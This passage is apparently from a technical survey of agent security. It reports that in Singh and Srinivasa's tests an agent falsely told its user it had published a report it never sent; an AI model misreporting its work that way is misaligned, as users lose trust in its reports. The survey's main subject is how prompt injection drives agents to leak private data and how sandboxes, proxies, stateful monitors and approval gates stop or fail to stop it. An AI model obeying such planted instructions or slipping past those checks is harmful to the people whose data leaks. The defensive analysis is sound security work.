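But a legitimate connection also needed permission at every level. Developers who used a library had to grant its permissions to their own code too, unless the library's author had written special code to make this unnecessary. A developer who wanted to restrict only which files a program could read still had to work out every other permission it needed. OpenJDK reports that the easiest solution was to grant every permission. The checks were also so slow that Java left them off by default.

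When *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) proposed permanently disabling Java's Security Manager, over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions. More than 1,200 had to raise their own permissions, because even getting the local time could require reading a file that the application wasn't allowed to read. Java's maintainers had about 4,000 tests for the system, including some to make sure that known escapes didn't work again. Few applications enabled the Security Manager, and in the maintainers' experience, most of those that did granted all permissions anyway.

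Java 24 turned off the Security Manager. Mullan and Buckley offer no replacement inside Java and advise developers to use containers, hypervisors or operating-system mechanisms such as seccomp. Their main reasons are that the Security Manager took too much work to maintain and was little used, so the decision doesn't prove that isolation within Java was impossible. OpenJDK also argued that the Security Manager was weak against hostile code. It could not stop attacks that exploit speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions ahead of time and leaves traces of secret data. It also failed to address 19 of the 25 kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous. Firmstone objected to the withdrawal on the grounds of least privilege in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*.

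### Python and Node.js

Since version 3.8, Python has supported audit hooks, which are functions the interpreter calls when a program does something sensitive, such as importing a module or connecting to an address. A hook can record the event or stop it by raising an error, and Python's normal interface has no way to remove one. In the help-desk agent, a hook could catch `notefmt`'s connection if the library used Python's own networking functions. A native extension that opened a connection without those functions would not trigger the hook.

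Dower says the hooks are not a sandbox. People had tried many times to build one inside CPython, the standard interpreter, and every attempt had failed because Python itself needs the dangerous functions. Removing the ability to compile text into code, for example, breaks ordinary imports, but keeping it for imports gives restricted code too many indirect ways to reach it. Dower therefore designed the hooks mainly for detection.

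Some people used audit hooks as a sandbox anyway. Python developer vstinner (2021) reported that a hacking competition had built a challenge on them, and that participants then sent several of their escapes to Python's security team as vulnerabilities. vstinner replied that the design explicitly excludes this use.

A guard inside Python can still be useful if something outside Python limits what the process can reach. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of language models as programmers, uses such a guard to measure what a model's code computes, and a separate operating-system sandbox to limit the process. The researchers install the guard in a folder that the code can't change. Because Python can be started without loading the guard, they also look for signs of this and quarantine any run that shows them.

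Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has a permission model that can deny a program access to files, the network, child processes and native extensions. The *Permissions* documentation for version 26.14 calls the model a "seat belt" for trusted code and warns that malicious code can bypass it. The restrictions apply to the whole process, so they can't allow `post_report` to use the network while denying it to `save_note`. The version 20 documentation also described permissions for individual modules, which could limit third-party dependencies, but the current page no longer includes them.

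The project's claim is modest because its threat model treats all the code Node.js is asked to run as trusted, including every dependency from npm. That is reasonable for a web server whose developers chose its libraries, but it excludes the hostile dependency that an agent's developer may be worried about. The permission model also has gaps that don't require an unusual attacker. Its file rules cover Node's main file module but not every other route to a file, such as the database module. If a program gives up a permission while running, any file or connection it has already opened stays open. The OpenJS Foundation's *OpenJS Security Update Q1 26* (2026) reports three vulnerabilities that let code bypass the permission model.

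Java and Node.js both add restrictions to a runtime in which code could otherwise do almost anything. Every library function that reaches a file or the network needs a check, and missing one lets code bypass the restrictions. WebAssembly code starts with no access, so a forgotten import leaves it with too little access. The record is therefore strong evidence against securing an ordinary Python agent from within, but weaker evidence against WebAssembly. WebAssembly hosts could still end up with Java's problems if they keep adding powerful functions for components to import. For now, most agent developers work with a Python or JavaScript process that has no such boundary. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also lacks one and doesn't claim to isolate code.

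### Moving only the decision to another process

A developer who can't isolate the tools could move the policy instead. In the simplest version, the agent asks a separate policy server before each call:

```python
if not policy_server.ask(name, args, user, session):
    return {"is_error": True, "content": "Permission denied"}
result = TOOLS[name](**args)
```

Code in the agent's process can no longer change the rules, because the rules are in another process's memory. But the `if` statement that acts on the decision is still in the agent's process, so a library that replaces `call_tool` can ignore a refusal or skip the check.

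*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a stronger arrangement called ARM, a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. ARM receives each tool call and forwards it only if the policy allows, so a refusal takes effect outside the agent. It also tracks where a session's data came from. Chinaei claims that ARM has all three of Anderson's properties. By this account, it is tamper-proof because it runs in a separate process, and people can verify it because its rules are deterministic and its code is only about 910 lines long.

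The separate process matters more than ARM's other protections. ARM stores each session's permissions in frozen Python objects. Freezing prevents accidental changes, but code in the same process can deliberately bypass it, despite Chinaei's claim that neither the agent nor any tool can modify the objects. Agents that don't use MCP can call ARM's engine directly before each tool runs, but loading the engine into the agent's process to do this removes the separation. Chinaei's threat model assumes that the attacker can't modify the agent's code, so it doesn't cover a malicious library inside the agent.

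ARM's claim to complete mediation is weaker. Suppose the developer turns the help-desk tools into MCP servers and puts ARM in front of them. The model issues a call to save a note, and ARM approves and forwards it. The notes server then runs `save_note`, which calls `tidy`, and `tidy` sends its metrics straight to the library's maker. That message doesn't pass through ARM, because it starts in the server and ARM only sits between the agent and the server. *ActPlane* (2026) identifies the same gap in tool-call checks generally.

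The table shows what hostile code in the same process as a tool could do under each arrangement. In every row except the last, that process makes its own network connections.

| Arrangement | Change the rules | Use the reporting service after a refusal | Send data to another host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and policy in the process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy server, check in the process | No | Yes | Yes |
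| Separate proxy, key in the process | No | Yes, by connecting directly | Yes |
| Separate proxy that holds the key | No | No | Yes |
| Same proxy, and no other network route | No | No | No |

Millstone and colleagues' proxy corresponds to the fourth row. Keeping the key outside the process makes a direct connection to the reporting service useless, but a library doesn't need the company's key to send a customer's message to its own server.

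Chinaei acknowledges that complete mediation depends on the operator routing every tool call through ARM, which "is an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee." Even routing every call is not enough if the tools have their own network access. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues argue in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) that enforcement has to happen where the system resolves file paths, starts processes and connects sockets.

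## Are calls approved one by one safe together in one turn?

Suppose the developer has closed both earlier gaps. Each help-desk tool does only what its call describes, and the check runs where no library can alter it. The company's workspace at the reporting service is open to an outside contractor, who studies complaint trends and shouldn't receive customers' personal details. An employee asks the agent to report on the latest complaint, and the model makes two calls:

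```python
read_ticket(number=4127)
# returns: "My parcel never came. Call me on 555-0142. Maria Ortiz"

post_report(host="reports.example.com", workspace="our-helpdesk",
            text="Late parcel. Call Maria Ortiz on 555-0142.")
```

The entry-point check allows the first call because this employee may read the ticket. It allows the second because the host and workspace are correct. Together, the calls give the contractor a customer's name and phone number. Either a hidden instruction in the ticket or a careless summary could have caused this. Both tools worked correctly, so a review of their code would find nothing to fix.

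### A rule about sequences of calls

The second call doesn't show where its text came from. If Maria Ortiz were the company's press officer and the employee had typed her number into the request, the same call would be harmless. The company's rule therefore has to cover what happened before the call. A strict rule would bar the agent from posting a report after it has read a ticket in the same session.

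The rule lets the agent read the ticket, post the report, or post the report and then read the ticket, but it forbids reading the ticket and then posting the report. A check without memory judges each call alone, so it gives the same answer to a given call whatever came before it. If it allows both calls, it also allows them in the forbidden order. If it refuses either one, it blocks a call that the rule permits on its own. No check without memory can therefore enforce the rule, however carefully it examines the arguments of each call.

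The example's `allowed` function does receive the session, but it reads only a flag that no tool call changes. To enforce the rule, it needs a record of earlier calls, which would make it a stateful monitor. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines such a monitor by three things:

- an initial state, μ₀
- a decision function, which takes the current state and a requested call and returns "allowed" or "denied" along with a new state
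- an update function, which changes the state after other events, such as the arrival of untrusted text

Agenra's limit on the number of sends is also a stateful rule, because the core has to remember how many remain.

### Shared context and the limits of one sandbox

The phone number passed from one tool to the other through the model's context, the text that the model receives each time it runs. Pirch and colleagues examined how four open-source agents handle this context. They chose OpenClaw for its broad features, IronClaw for its focus on security, Nanobot for its small code base and NVIDIA's NemoClaw because it runs an existing agent inside a sandbox. In all four, tools called one after another share a single context and leave their intermediate results there, so a faulty or malicious tool can influence the next one.

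None of the four agents deliberately separates one tool's data from another's. Some separation happens by accident when an agent summarises its context to save space. But a summary can also carry a planted instruction into the text files the agents use as long-term memory, where it may affect later sessions.

Pirch and colleagues rate NemoClaw's sandboxing as fully implemented and its isolation between tools as absent. A sandbox around the whole help-desk agent would have the same weakness. It has to let `read_ticket` open the ticket store and `post_report` connect to the reporting service, so S, the set of effects it permits, contains everything the disclosure needs. The kernel would allow the file read and then the connection, because each is permitted.

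Giving each tool its own sandbox doesn't solve the problem either. The first sandbox correctly returns the ticket's text to the model, and the model passes the phone number to the second sandbox as an ordinary argument.

Wang and Zheng say the dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta". They argue that confining one process can't separate the three, because a legitimate step often needs them all. The help-desk agent has all three as soon as it reads a ticket, because the customer's message is both private and untrusted, and the agent can send data out through `post_report`.

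### Removing a tool after an untrusted read

The most direct remedy is to take `post_report` away when the agent reads a ticket. Dongol calls this a fence. The monitor's state is the set of tools the agent still holds, and it allows a call only if the tool is in that set. In the help-desk agent, the developer could put this in front of the existing check, assuming that `allowed` now has a rule for each of the three tools:

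```python
session.tools = {"read_ticket", "save_note", "post_report"}

def decide(name, args, user, session):
    if name not in session.tools:
        return False
    if not allowed(name, args, user, session):
        return False
    if name == "read_ticket":
        session.tools.discard("post_report")   # before the text arrives
    return True
```

A session might then go as follows:

| Call | Tools held before | Decision | Tools held after |
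|---|---|---|---|
| `post_report` with yesterday's totals | All three | Allow | All three |
| `read_ticket` for 4127 | All three | Allow | `read_ticket`, `save_note` |
| `save_note` about 4127 | `read_ticket`, `save_note` | Allow | `read_ticket`, `save_note` |
| `post_report` with the phone number | `read_ticket`, `save_note` | Refuse | `read_ticket`, `save_note` |

The two `post_report` calls get different results because the state changed between them. The fourth call fails whether the model was following a hidden instruction or merely wrote a bad summary.

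Whether removing a tool prevents a leak depends on when the agent removes it. Dongol compares three agents that remove their sending tool at different points. The first reads an untrusted email and then a secret before removing the tool, so an injected call can send the secret before the tool is gone. The second removes the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret. This protects the new secret, but an injected call can still send private data the agent already had in memory. Only the third, which removes the tool before its first untrusted read, gives an injected call no chance to send private data.

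To prove that a fence works, Dongol needs a definition of security that doesn't forbid useful disclosures. For example, an assistant might be allowed to send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who plants the instruction "send your calendar" learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed. If the instruction adds "also include the reset code", the attacker learns something new. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if an attacker can't use it to distinguish any two sets of private data that the reference agent would have kept indistinguishable.

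The main theorem, which Dongol checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, is that an agent is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently removes every tool an injection could call. The theorem covers an attacker who sees the content and order of outgoing messages but not their timing. It assumes that each injection causes a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection.

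The theorem also requires a trusted component to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. The help-desk agent has no such plan, because its model selects each call during the run. The strict rule still holds for this agent, since no `post_report` call can start once the tool is gone. But the theorem's broader conclusion about what an attacker can learn doesn't apply.

The fence keeps this agent from finishing its task. The employee wanted a report on a complaint, but the agent can no longer send one after reading the complaint. Dongol points out that relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the tool too. A monitor that refuses every call would pass the test, so developers must measure task completion separately.

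An employee's approval could restore the lost ability, but its safety depends on what the employee approves. If the approval covers the next use of `post_report`, an injected call can use it first to post private data, and the monitor then blocks the report the employee meant to approve. If the approval covers the exact text, an injected call gets through only when its text is the same. Dongol found that this version is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages. An attacker who can also time them may learn whether a private value equals the approved text, which is a much smaller leak.

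A fence also has to last as long as the untrusted text does. A developer might restore `post_report` at the start of each session, assuming the context is empty. But if the agent has saved part of a ticket in its long-term memory, the new session starts with both the tool and the untrusted text.

### Tracking where each value came from

The fence blocks every report after a ticket has been read, even one that contains only the employee's own words. ARM, Chinaei's proxy between the agent and its tool servers, tries to be more selective by recording where data came from. It builds a graph with a node for each tool call, result and refused call. Edges link each call to the results it produced, and each result to the later calls that used it. Every piece of data has one of five trust levels. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, the user's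 messages and the operator's instructions.

Before a call runs, ARM follows the edges backwards and finds the least trusted data that contributed to it:

MinTrust(v) = min τ(u), taken over all data u among the ancestors of call v,

where τ(u) is the trust level of u. By default, ARM refuses the call if the result is lower than "trusted tool output". A report that used ticket 4127 has an untrusted ancestor, so ARM refuses it, even if another tool reformatted the text in between. A report based only on the employee's request passes. The fields of one result can have different levels, so a contact's name could be trusted and the email address next to it untrusted.

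The hard part is listing the data that contributed to a call, which ARM's algorithm takes as given. The list is easy to make when ordinary code copies a value. But a language model writes the report's text after reading everything in its context, and it can describe a ticket without repeating any phrase from it. If the developer counts the whole context as input, one ticket lowers the trust of every later call, and ARM becomes as restrictive as the fence. Counting only text that visibly matches would miss paraphrases.

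The trust levels also measure how reliable data is, not how secret it is. ARM's trust rule blocks the phone number because it came from a customer, but a salary from the company's own payroll database could count as trusted output and pass. ARM's other layers check for particular file paths and patterns that resemble credentials, so they would not catch a salary either.

Unusually, ARM deals with what a refusal reveals. If ARM refuses to let the model read a protected file, the model can still infer that the file exists and mention this in a report. Chinaei calls this causality laundering. To prevent it, ARM links each refusal to the next tool call and blocks that call too. The link is only a guess that the refusal influenced the next call, as Chinaei acknowledges. ARM will therefore block some harmless calls and miss a leak that comes several calls later. As written, the algorithm also records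 the second refusal, which could then block the call after it.

Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built attacks: one that exploited a refusal, one that passed untrusted text through a formatting tool and one that used an untrusted field from a mixed result. ARM blocked all three in under a millisecond each. A simpler check, which only looked for the argument's value somewhere in the session's history, missed all three. But Chinaei designed each attack so that blocking it required one of ARM's special features, and did not measure how often ARM would block ordinary work. A help desk would need that figure most, because almost everything it does depends on text from customers. ARM also has no way yet for a trusted program to examine a value and raise its trust level, so the employee's ordinary request to summarise a complaint would fail every time.

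### Separate contexts and separate stages

Another approach is to keep the ticket's text away from the model that writes reports. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own context, with only the data the operation needs and explicit channels for input and output. The application could shorten or clean a tool's output before passing it on. They add that an agent serving several people would also need to keep each person's session data and tool workspace separate. None of the four agents they studied works this way, so they present the approach as a feasible design and don't report its overhead.

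A model that starts each step with a fresh context may need the task explained again, which adds time and expense, and it may miss something that an earlier result would have made obvious. The developer also has to decide in advance what each step needs. Most importantly, some information must still pass between the steps, or the report would have no connection to the complaint.

Sandlock can enforce this kind of separation with the operating system. Wang and Zheng let a developer split a task into stages joined by pipes, with different limits on each stage. The stage that handles untrusted content can have no network, and the stage with the network can have no access to the private files. In the help-desk agent, the developer could replace the free-text report with a category:

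```
stage 1: classify one ticket
    read:     /tickets/4127, /usr, /lib
    connect:  nothing

pipe:         "billing", "delivery", "fault" or "other"

stage 2: post the category
    read:     /usr, /lib
    connect:  reports.example.com
```

Stage 1 has no network access, so it can't call a remote model and instead runs a small classifier on the company's own machine. If the ticket contains the instruction "send this customer's number to the contractor", the classifier may follow it, but Stage 1 can only write to the pipe. Stage 2 has network access but can't open the ticket.

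Sandlock enforces the limits on the two stages but doesn't check the data piped between them. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a hijacked first stage can still control the bytes that the second one receives. In their example, one stage reads a secret file and pipes the contents to another that isn't allowed to open the file. The second stage gets the secret anyway because the developer chose to send it.

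In the help-desk version, a separate piece of trusted code has to reject anything on the pipe except the four permitted words, so each ticket can transmit at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A hostile customer can get a complaint filed in the wrong category but can't send a phone number through the pipe. Stage 1 can read only one ticket. If it could read the whole store, the customer could submit many tickets and extract another customer's number two bits at a time.

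This design stops the disclosure without removing `post_report`, and it doesn't depend on guessing which text influenced the model. But the employee now receives categories instead of summaries. If the contractor needs to know why parcels are late, the developer has to let more information through the channel, and every free-text field could again carry a phone number. The main agent must also stay out of the sequence, because if its model reads the ticket for another purpose and can still call `post_report` with its own text, the disclosure becomes possible again.

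### Logins that outlast the call they were for

Tools can also share authority. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, studied MCP servers that log in to an outside service once and keep using that login. One server uses a powerful access token to log in to the messaging service Slack when it starts. Any program that can reach the server can then read or post messages through it without having the token. The researchers call this caller identity confusion, because the server doesn't establish who is making each request.

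Part of the cause is that an MCP server receives its requests through an agent, with no standard field to identify the person or program behind them, whereas in an ordinary web application the user's identity usually comes with each request. Developers can't rely on a language model to pass that identity along, so they often authorise the server once and keep the result.

To look for this problem in source code, the researchers built MCPAuthChecker, which works in three steps:

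1. It finds the place in the code where each incoming tool call starts to run. This takes some effort, because developers register tools in at least seven different ways.
2. It follows the possible paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and looks for an authorisation check that applies to the current call.
3. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, it starts the server and makes a test call. If the call succeeds under an earlier login, the server isn't authorising each call.

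Huang and colleagues compared the tool's results with a manual examination of 100 projects. Its recall for authorisation was 92.3% in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%. They then ran it on 6,137 servers and classified 2,846 (46.4%) as insecure. Their breakdown lists 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Among the servers with a verdict, about 53% were insecure.

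Most of these servers don't have the cached login that gives the problem its name. The categories in the breakdown add up to 1,279 servers with no authorisation check, 242 with a cached authorisation and 1,639 with checks that are incomplete or depend on state in memory. These groups total more than 2,846, so some servers must be in more than one. Popular projects did no better. Only 23 of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure.

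An insecure server is open to the attack the researchers describe only if the attacker can reach it. Some MCP servers run as local processes that communicate only with the program that started them, and the 46.4% figure doesn't separate these from servers that accept connections over a network. In a separate examination of 87 projects with over 1,000 stars, eight had authentication flaws that could let an outsider run commands on the server. The developers of two of the eight already knew about the flaws.

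The study concerns different callers of one server, so it doesn't measure how often two tools in the same agent interfere. The help-desk agent could still have the problem if the reporting service's tools ran as a shared MCP server. A manager's agent could log in, and an hour later a trainee's agent could call the same server and post with the manager's authority. The trainee's call would never pass through the check in the manager's agent. To prevent this, the server has to link each authorisation to a caller and check it on every call. The application would have to supply the caller's identity in a form that the model can't change.

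### When one call waits and another runs

Finally, calls issued together can overlap in time, because many frameworks run them in parallel. Suppose the developer requires an employee's approval for `post_report`, and the model issues it together with a `save_note` call that records "Report sent to contractor". The agent pauses for approval, but the `save_note` call runs while the employee is still reading the report. If the employee then rejects the report, the notes folder still says it was sent. The consequences would be worse if the second call had issued a refund.

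*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether an approval pause stops the other calls in the same step. Each test ran a small workflow, without a language model, that had an approval gate on one branch and an action on another, and recorded when the action took effect. Five of the six agent frameworks in the study have a gate that runs before a tool does: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the action on the other branch took effect during the pause. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's feedback only after the tool has run, so it has no such pause to test.

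These are four independent designs and one port, so a single programming mistake is an unlikely explanation. Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph to locate the problem more precisely. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch. An action in the same step as the gate finishes before LangGraph returns control to the program that requests the decision, so even an immediate rejection is too late.

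Whether this is a fault depends on what people expect a pause to do. LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that everything stops. Khan claims only that developers could reasonably expect more than they get, not that the frameworks break a formal promise.

The next question is how often models issue calls in this pattern. Khan connected four models to LangGraph and gave each one three tasks, 100 times per task:

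| Model | Leaks in 300 runs | Leaks with SoundGate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 | 0 |

In total, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked, or 18%. However, Khan chose the three tasks because they tended to produce the pattern. The test workflow also put the approval pause on one branch and the important action on another, so a leak was almost certain once the model issued its calls together, and one occurred every time it did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can trigger the problem, but the 18% rate applies to these tasks, not to agents in general.

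The result was different for ordinary work. Khan examined 431 turns with tool calls from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks in retail and air travel, using GPT-4o and a Claude model. In 71 of those turns, the model issued a call that would need approval, and it never combined one with a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Claude never issued more than one change in a turn, but GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 turns that included changes.

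Some tasks encourage models to issue several calls in one turn. The benchmark's own solutions require at least two changes in 60 of 165 tasks. When Khan wrote requests that clearly called for two independent actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. Newer models may behave differently, so a developer who relies on a model to issue one call at a time could lose that protection with the next model update.

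Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures in these frameworks. None describes one action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve another. People may not notice when this happens, but so far the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### SoundGate and its assumption

Khan argues that there are three possibilities when two actions run in parallel and a pause stops only one. The framework can make the other action wait until every decision in the step is complete, which is somewhat slower. Metis comes close to this by settling all pending permission questions before it starts the first approved call. The framework can also let the other action run, as the five frameworks do. The third possibility is that every action needs permission from a separate component just before it takes effect.

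SoundGate is a component of the third kind. It runs as its own process, and a wrapper of about 20 lines around each tool submits the action to it before carrying it out. Each action has an identifier for the run and a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. SoundGate then applies these tests in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the duplicate.
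3. If a person has rejected this action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The first test catches actions from background threads that keep running after a cancellation. The second covers a related fault in which LangGraph, when it resumes after a pause, reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, so an email sent before the pause can go out twice.

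During a pause, SoundGate holds only the actions that the developer has marked as needing approval. It would release an unmarked `save_note` at once. In Khan's live runs, SoundGate held the second action because the wrapper had marked it. The runs without SoundGate didn't require approval for that action, so some of the drop from 215 leaks to zero comes from this extra marking.

In 20 τ-bench retail tasks, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of only 1.1 milliseconds to each. Khan also proved the safety rules for a model of SoundGate's core and found no difference between that model and the real code over 12 million operations. The process had earlier uncovered two bugs, including one that could release the same action twice.

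All of this depends on complete mediation, since SoundGate controls only the actions that tools submit to it. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its actions go unchecked. Khan therefore adds limits that the kernel enforces. One option places the tool in a network namespace where it can reach only SoundGate. The other attaches small programs to the kernel that block connections and messages to any address other than SoundGate's. With either option, a tool without a wrapper causes an error the first time it tries to connect, so the developer can find and fix the omission.

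These two options cover the network but not files, shared memory or communication between local processes. For example, an unwrapped `save_note` could still write its note. Khan blocks all three with a strict seccomp filter, which refuses every file write. If a tool has to write files, a Landlock rule can limit those writes to the tool's own folder, but the rule doesn't cover shared memory or communication between local processes.

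SoundGate and the fence solve different problems. SoundGate holds a report until the employee makes a decision, but it doesn't detect whether the text contains a customer's phone number, so the employee still has to notice it.

The kernel limits can also block approved actions. The wrapper is supposed to carry out the action itself once SoundGate releases it, but a tool that can reach only SoundGate can't connect to the reporting service. This problem didn't arise in Khan's confined tests because they had no external dependencies. In a working help desk, a trusted program outside the tool's sandbox would have to send the approved report.

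## What a process sandbox closes, what it leaves open and how the two are combined

A host mediator is a trusted component that carries out approved requests for a sandboxed tool. As long as `post_report` has no network access, nobody needs to judge what its reports contain, but once a mediator sends them, something has to decide which ones to send. The last disagreement between the two camps is about that decision: whether a sandbox can replace the entry-point check or only support it.

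For some tools, a process sandbox can replace the permission check inside the application. If every effect the sandbox permits is acceptable no matter why it happens, the application doesn't need to examine any calls. A date converter with no access to files or the network meets this condition. `post_report` doesn't, because a sandbox that lets it deliver a good report also lets it deliver a customer's phone number.

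When a developer uses both kinds of enforcement, the sandbox keeps E(t, v) within S, so the effects that the policy's author didn't expect satisfy

E(t, v) \ D(t, v) ⊆ S \ D(t, v).

The right-hand side is everything the sandbox permits beyond what the author expected the call to do. A developer can shrink it by giving each tool a smaller S, or by having a mediator handle requests that S would otherwise have to allow.

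### Five versions of one coding agent

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured what each combination stops and what drawbacks it has. Their agent used a small Gemma model running locally to do minor repository jobs, such as fixing a function or uploading a status report. In the attacks, text in a file that the agent read told it to send out a secret or change a protected file. Some instructions named the service that receives the agent's legitimate status reports. Every setup let the agent read the secret, because coding agents often need to read configuration files.

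The five configurations were:

1. No controls.
2. A guard, which is an entry-point check on file paths, shell commands and the destination of web requests.
3. A sandbox with no network, in which the protected files are read-only.
4. The guard and the sandbox, with a host mediator that sends any web request the guard approves.
5. The same combination, with a payload check on what each request contains.

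The researchers ran every task twice in each configuration. The pilot had seven attack tasks and four ordinary ones (110 runs), and the expanded set had 18 and 12 (300 runs). A run counted as harmful if the secret reached either of two test servers, if the agent contacted the forbidden server, or if a protected file changed. They checked this in the files and the servers' records, because a control may log a block when the data has left by another route.

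| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Ordinary runs completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, expanded | Ordinary runs completed, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7/14 | 8/8 | 12/36 | 24/24 |
| Guard | 2/14 | 8/8 | 6/36 | 24/24 |
| Sandbox | 0/14 | 6/8 | 0/36 | 12/24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2/14 | 8/8 | 4/36 | 24/24 |
| The same with a payload check | 0/14 | 8/8 | 2/36 | 24/24 |

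Only the sandbox had no observed harm in either set, but it also failed every ordinary task that needed the network. One of the four ordinary tasks in the pilot needed it, as did six of the 12 in the expanded set, so the sandbox's success rates of 6/8 and 12/24 reflect the researchers' choice of tasks more than any general effect of sandboxing. Sandboxing would not lower the success rate of an agent that never needs the network.

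The mediator restored all the uploads, but it also delivered the secret to the approved service in two pilot runs and four expanded ones. The sandbox did not fail, because the mediator runs outside it and does not need a route through it. The guard received the full request but checked only the destination. A better rule in the same place could have blocked these requests, so Singh and Srinivasa treat the problem as a gap in the policy, not as a limit of checking at the call.

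In the expanded set, the combination still did better than the guard alone, because the sandbox prevented two changes to protected files that the guard had allowed. In a separate test, the agent tried to write to a protected file under another name. The guard allowed the write because it compared names, but the sandbox's read-only rule applied to the file itself.

The zeros deserve some caution. Half the pilot attacks and two-thirds of the expanded ones did no harm even without controls, so a harmless run doesn't always mean a control worked. The sandbox configurations also included a few simple checks in the agent's own software, which could refuse a call before it reached the sandbox. The study used one small model, hand-written attacks and two repeats. Even if the 36 runs had been independent, 0/36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 8%.

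A follow-up of 80 runs removed those extra checks and used existing products. The guard was SafeAgents, a proxy that scans the model's tool calls and refers some findings to a judge. The researchers used the same local model for the judge and the agent. The sandbox was NVIDIA's OpenShell. With OpenShell alone, none of the 12 attack runs caused harm, and the agent completed two of four ordinary runs. With SafeAgents and a mediator added, the agent completed all four ordinary runs, but two of the seven attack runs with a valid result were harmful.

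Twelve of the 80 runs had no valid result because the judge reached its output limit before giving a verdict. SafeAgents blocks the call when that happens, so the failures were safe, but they leave the comparison incomplete. If all the unscored mediated runs had been harmful, the figure would be 7/12. The two disclosures did not involve the judge, because the scanner found nothing in those requests and never passed them on.

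### Approving a destination and approving a payload

Singh and Srinivasa summarise the problem as "destination authorization is not payload authorization." Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe how payload authorization gets lost. A user's restriction might be "send this summary to Alice", but the resulting credential can send any mail, and the server tests only whether that credential is valid. No component checks the original restriction, even though each one checks something.

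*Environment Steering* (2026) advises policy writers to restrict a message's destination and never its content. It argues that if the trusted task names the recipient and the policy allows no other, private data can't reach an attacker, whatever the message contains. Scanning the text is fragile and blocks legitimate messages that happen to include a private value.

Both positions can be right, depending on who reads what the agent sends. A destination rule is enough if everyone at the destination is allowed to know everything the agent can read. In the help-desk example, an outside contractor reads the reports but isn't allowed to see customers' phone numbers, so approving the workspace as a destination is not enough. The secret in Singh and Srinivasa's tests is a similar case, because the reporting service was an appropriate destination for status reports but not for secrets.

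An approved host can also serve people the developer didn't consider. InfoQ (2026) reports that a malicious file made Claude Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own Files API. The sandbox had to allow Anthropic's address for the product to work, so the upload passed the destination check. Anthropic responded with a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to that virtual machine, which blocks requests made with an attacker's credential. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports a related problem in the sandboxes its developers used to train a model. Their proxy can match a request's path and method as well as its host, but some approved package registries could be used to obtain the solution to the programming task. The developers concluded that a policy has to fit the task as well as the host.

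### What payload checks cost

The payload check in the fifth configuration refused any request that contained a complete line from the secrets file. This stopped both disclosures in the pilot without losing an upload. In the expanded set, one attack got past the check in both repeats because the model sent the secret in a form that didn't match any of those lines. The planted instruction hadn't asked for that form, so a check for known text can fail even when the attacker isn't trying to avoid it. The researchers' own detector missed three disclosures in a separate 72-run study, and they found them only on re-examination.

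The 72-run study also tested a stateful monitor, which refused every web request and shell command once the agent had read a named sensitive file. The monitor stopped the disclosures, but it also refused all ten web requests and shell commands that the agent made after such a read in ordinary tasks.

The most reliable approach was to list what the mediator may send instead of what it may not. In a 12-run experiment, the mediator accepted only four exact versions of a fixed public status message. It refused both attacks, but it also refused both legitimate uploads because the model had written the line break in a different notation. After each of the four refusals, the agent falsely told the user that it had published the report, and it never tried again.

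In a final experiment of four runs, the check allowed harmless differences in formatting and compared the content with the approved message. Both uploads arrived and neither attack did. Strict formatting rules had caused the earlier loss, so checking the payload doesn't have to block useful work. But the researchers designed this version after studying the failures, and it handles only one fixed message to one service. It can't be applied to a report that summarises a complaint in free text, because there is no approved version to compare the report with.

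A mediator can consider what the agent has read instead of examining the words. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that labels data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it. Its example policy allows a request if the agent has read nothing untrusted, or if the destination is allowed to read what the agent has read. Customers' tickets are untrusted and the contractor isn't allowed to read them, so Flowsh would block a report to the contractor once the agent had read a ticket. However, the policy would let an agent that had read only trusted data send it anywhere, so it wouldn't stop the agent from carelessly sending out a summary of the company's payroll.

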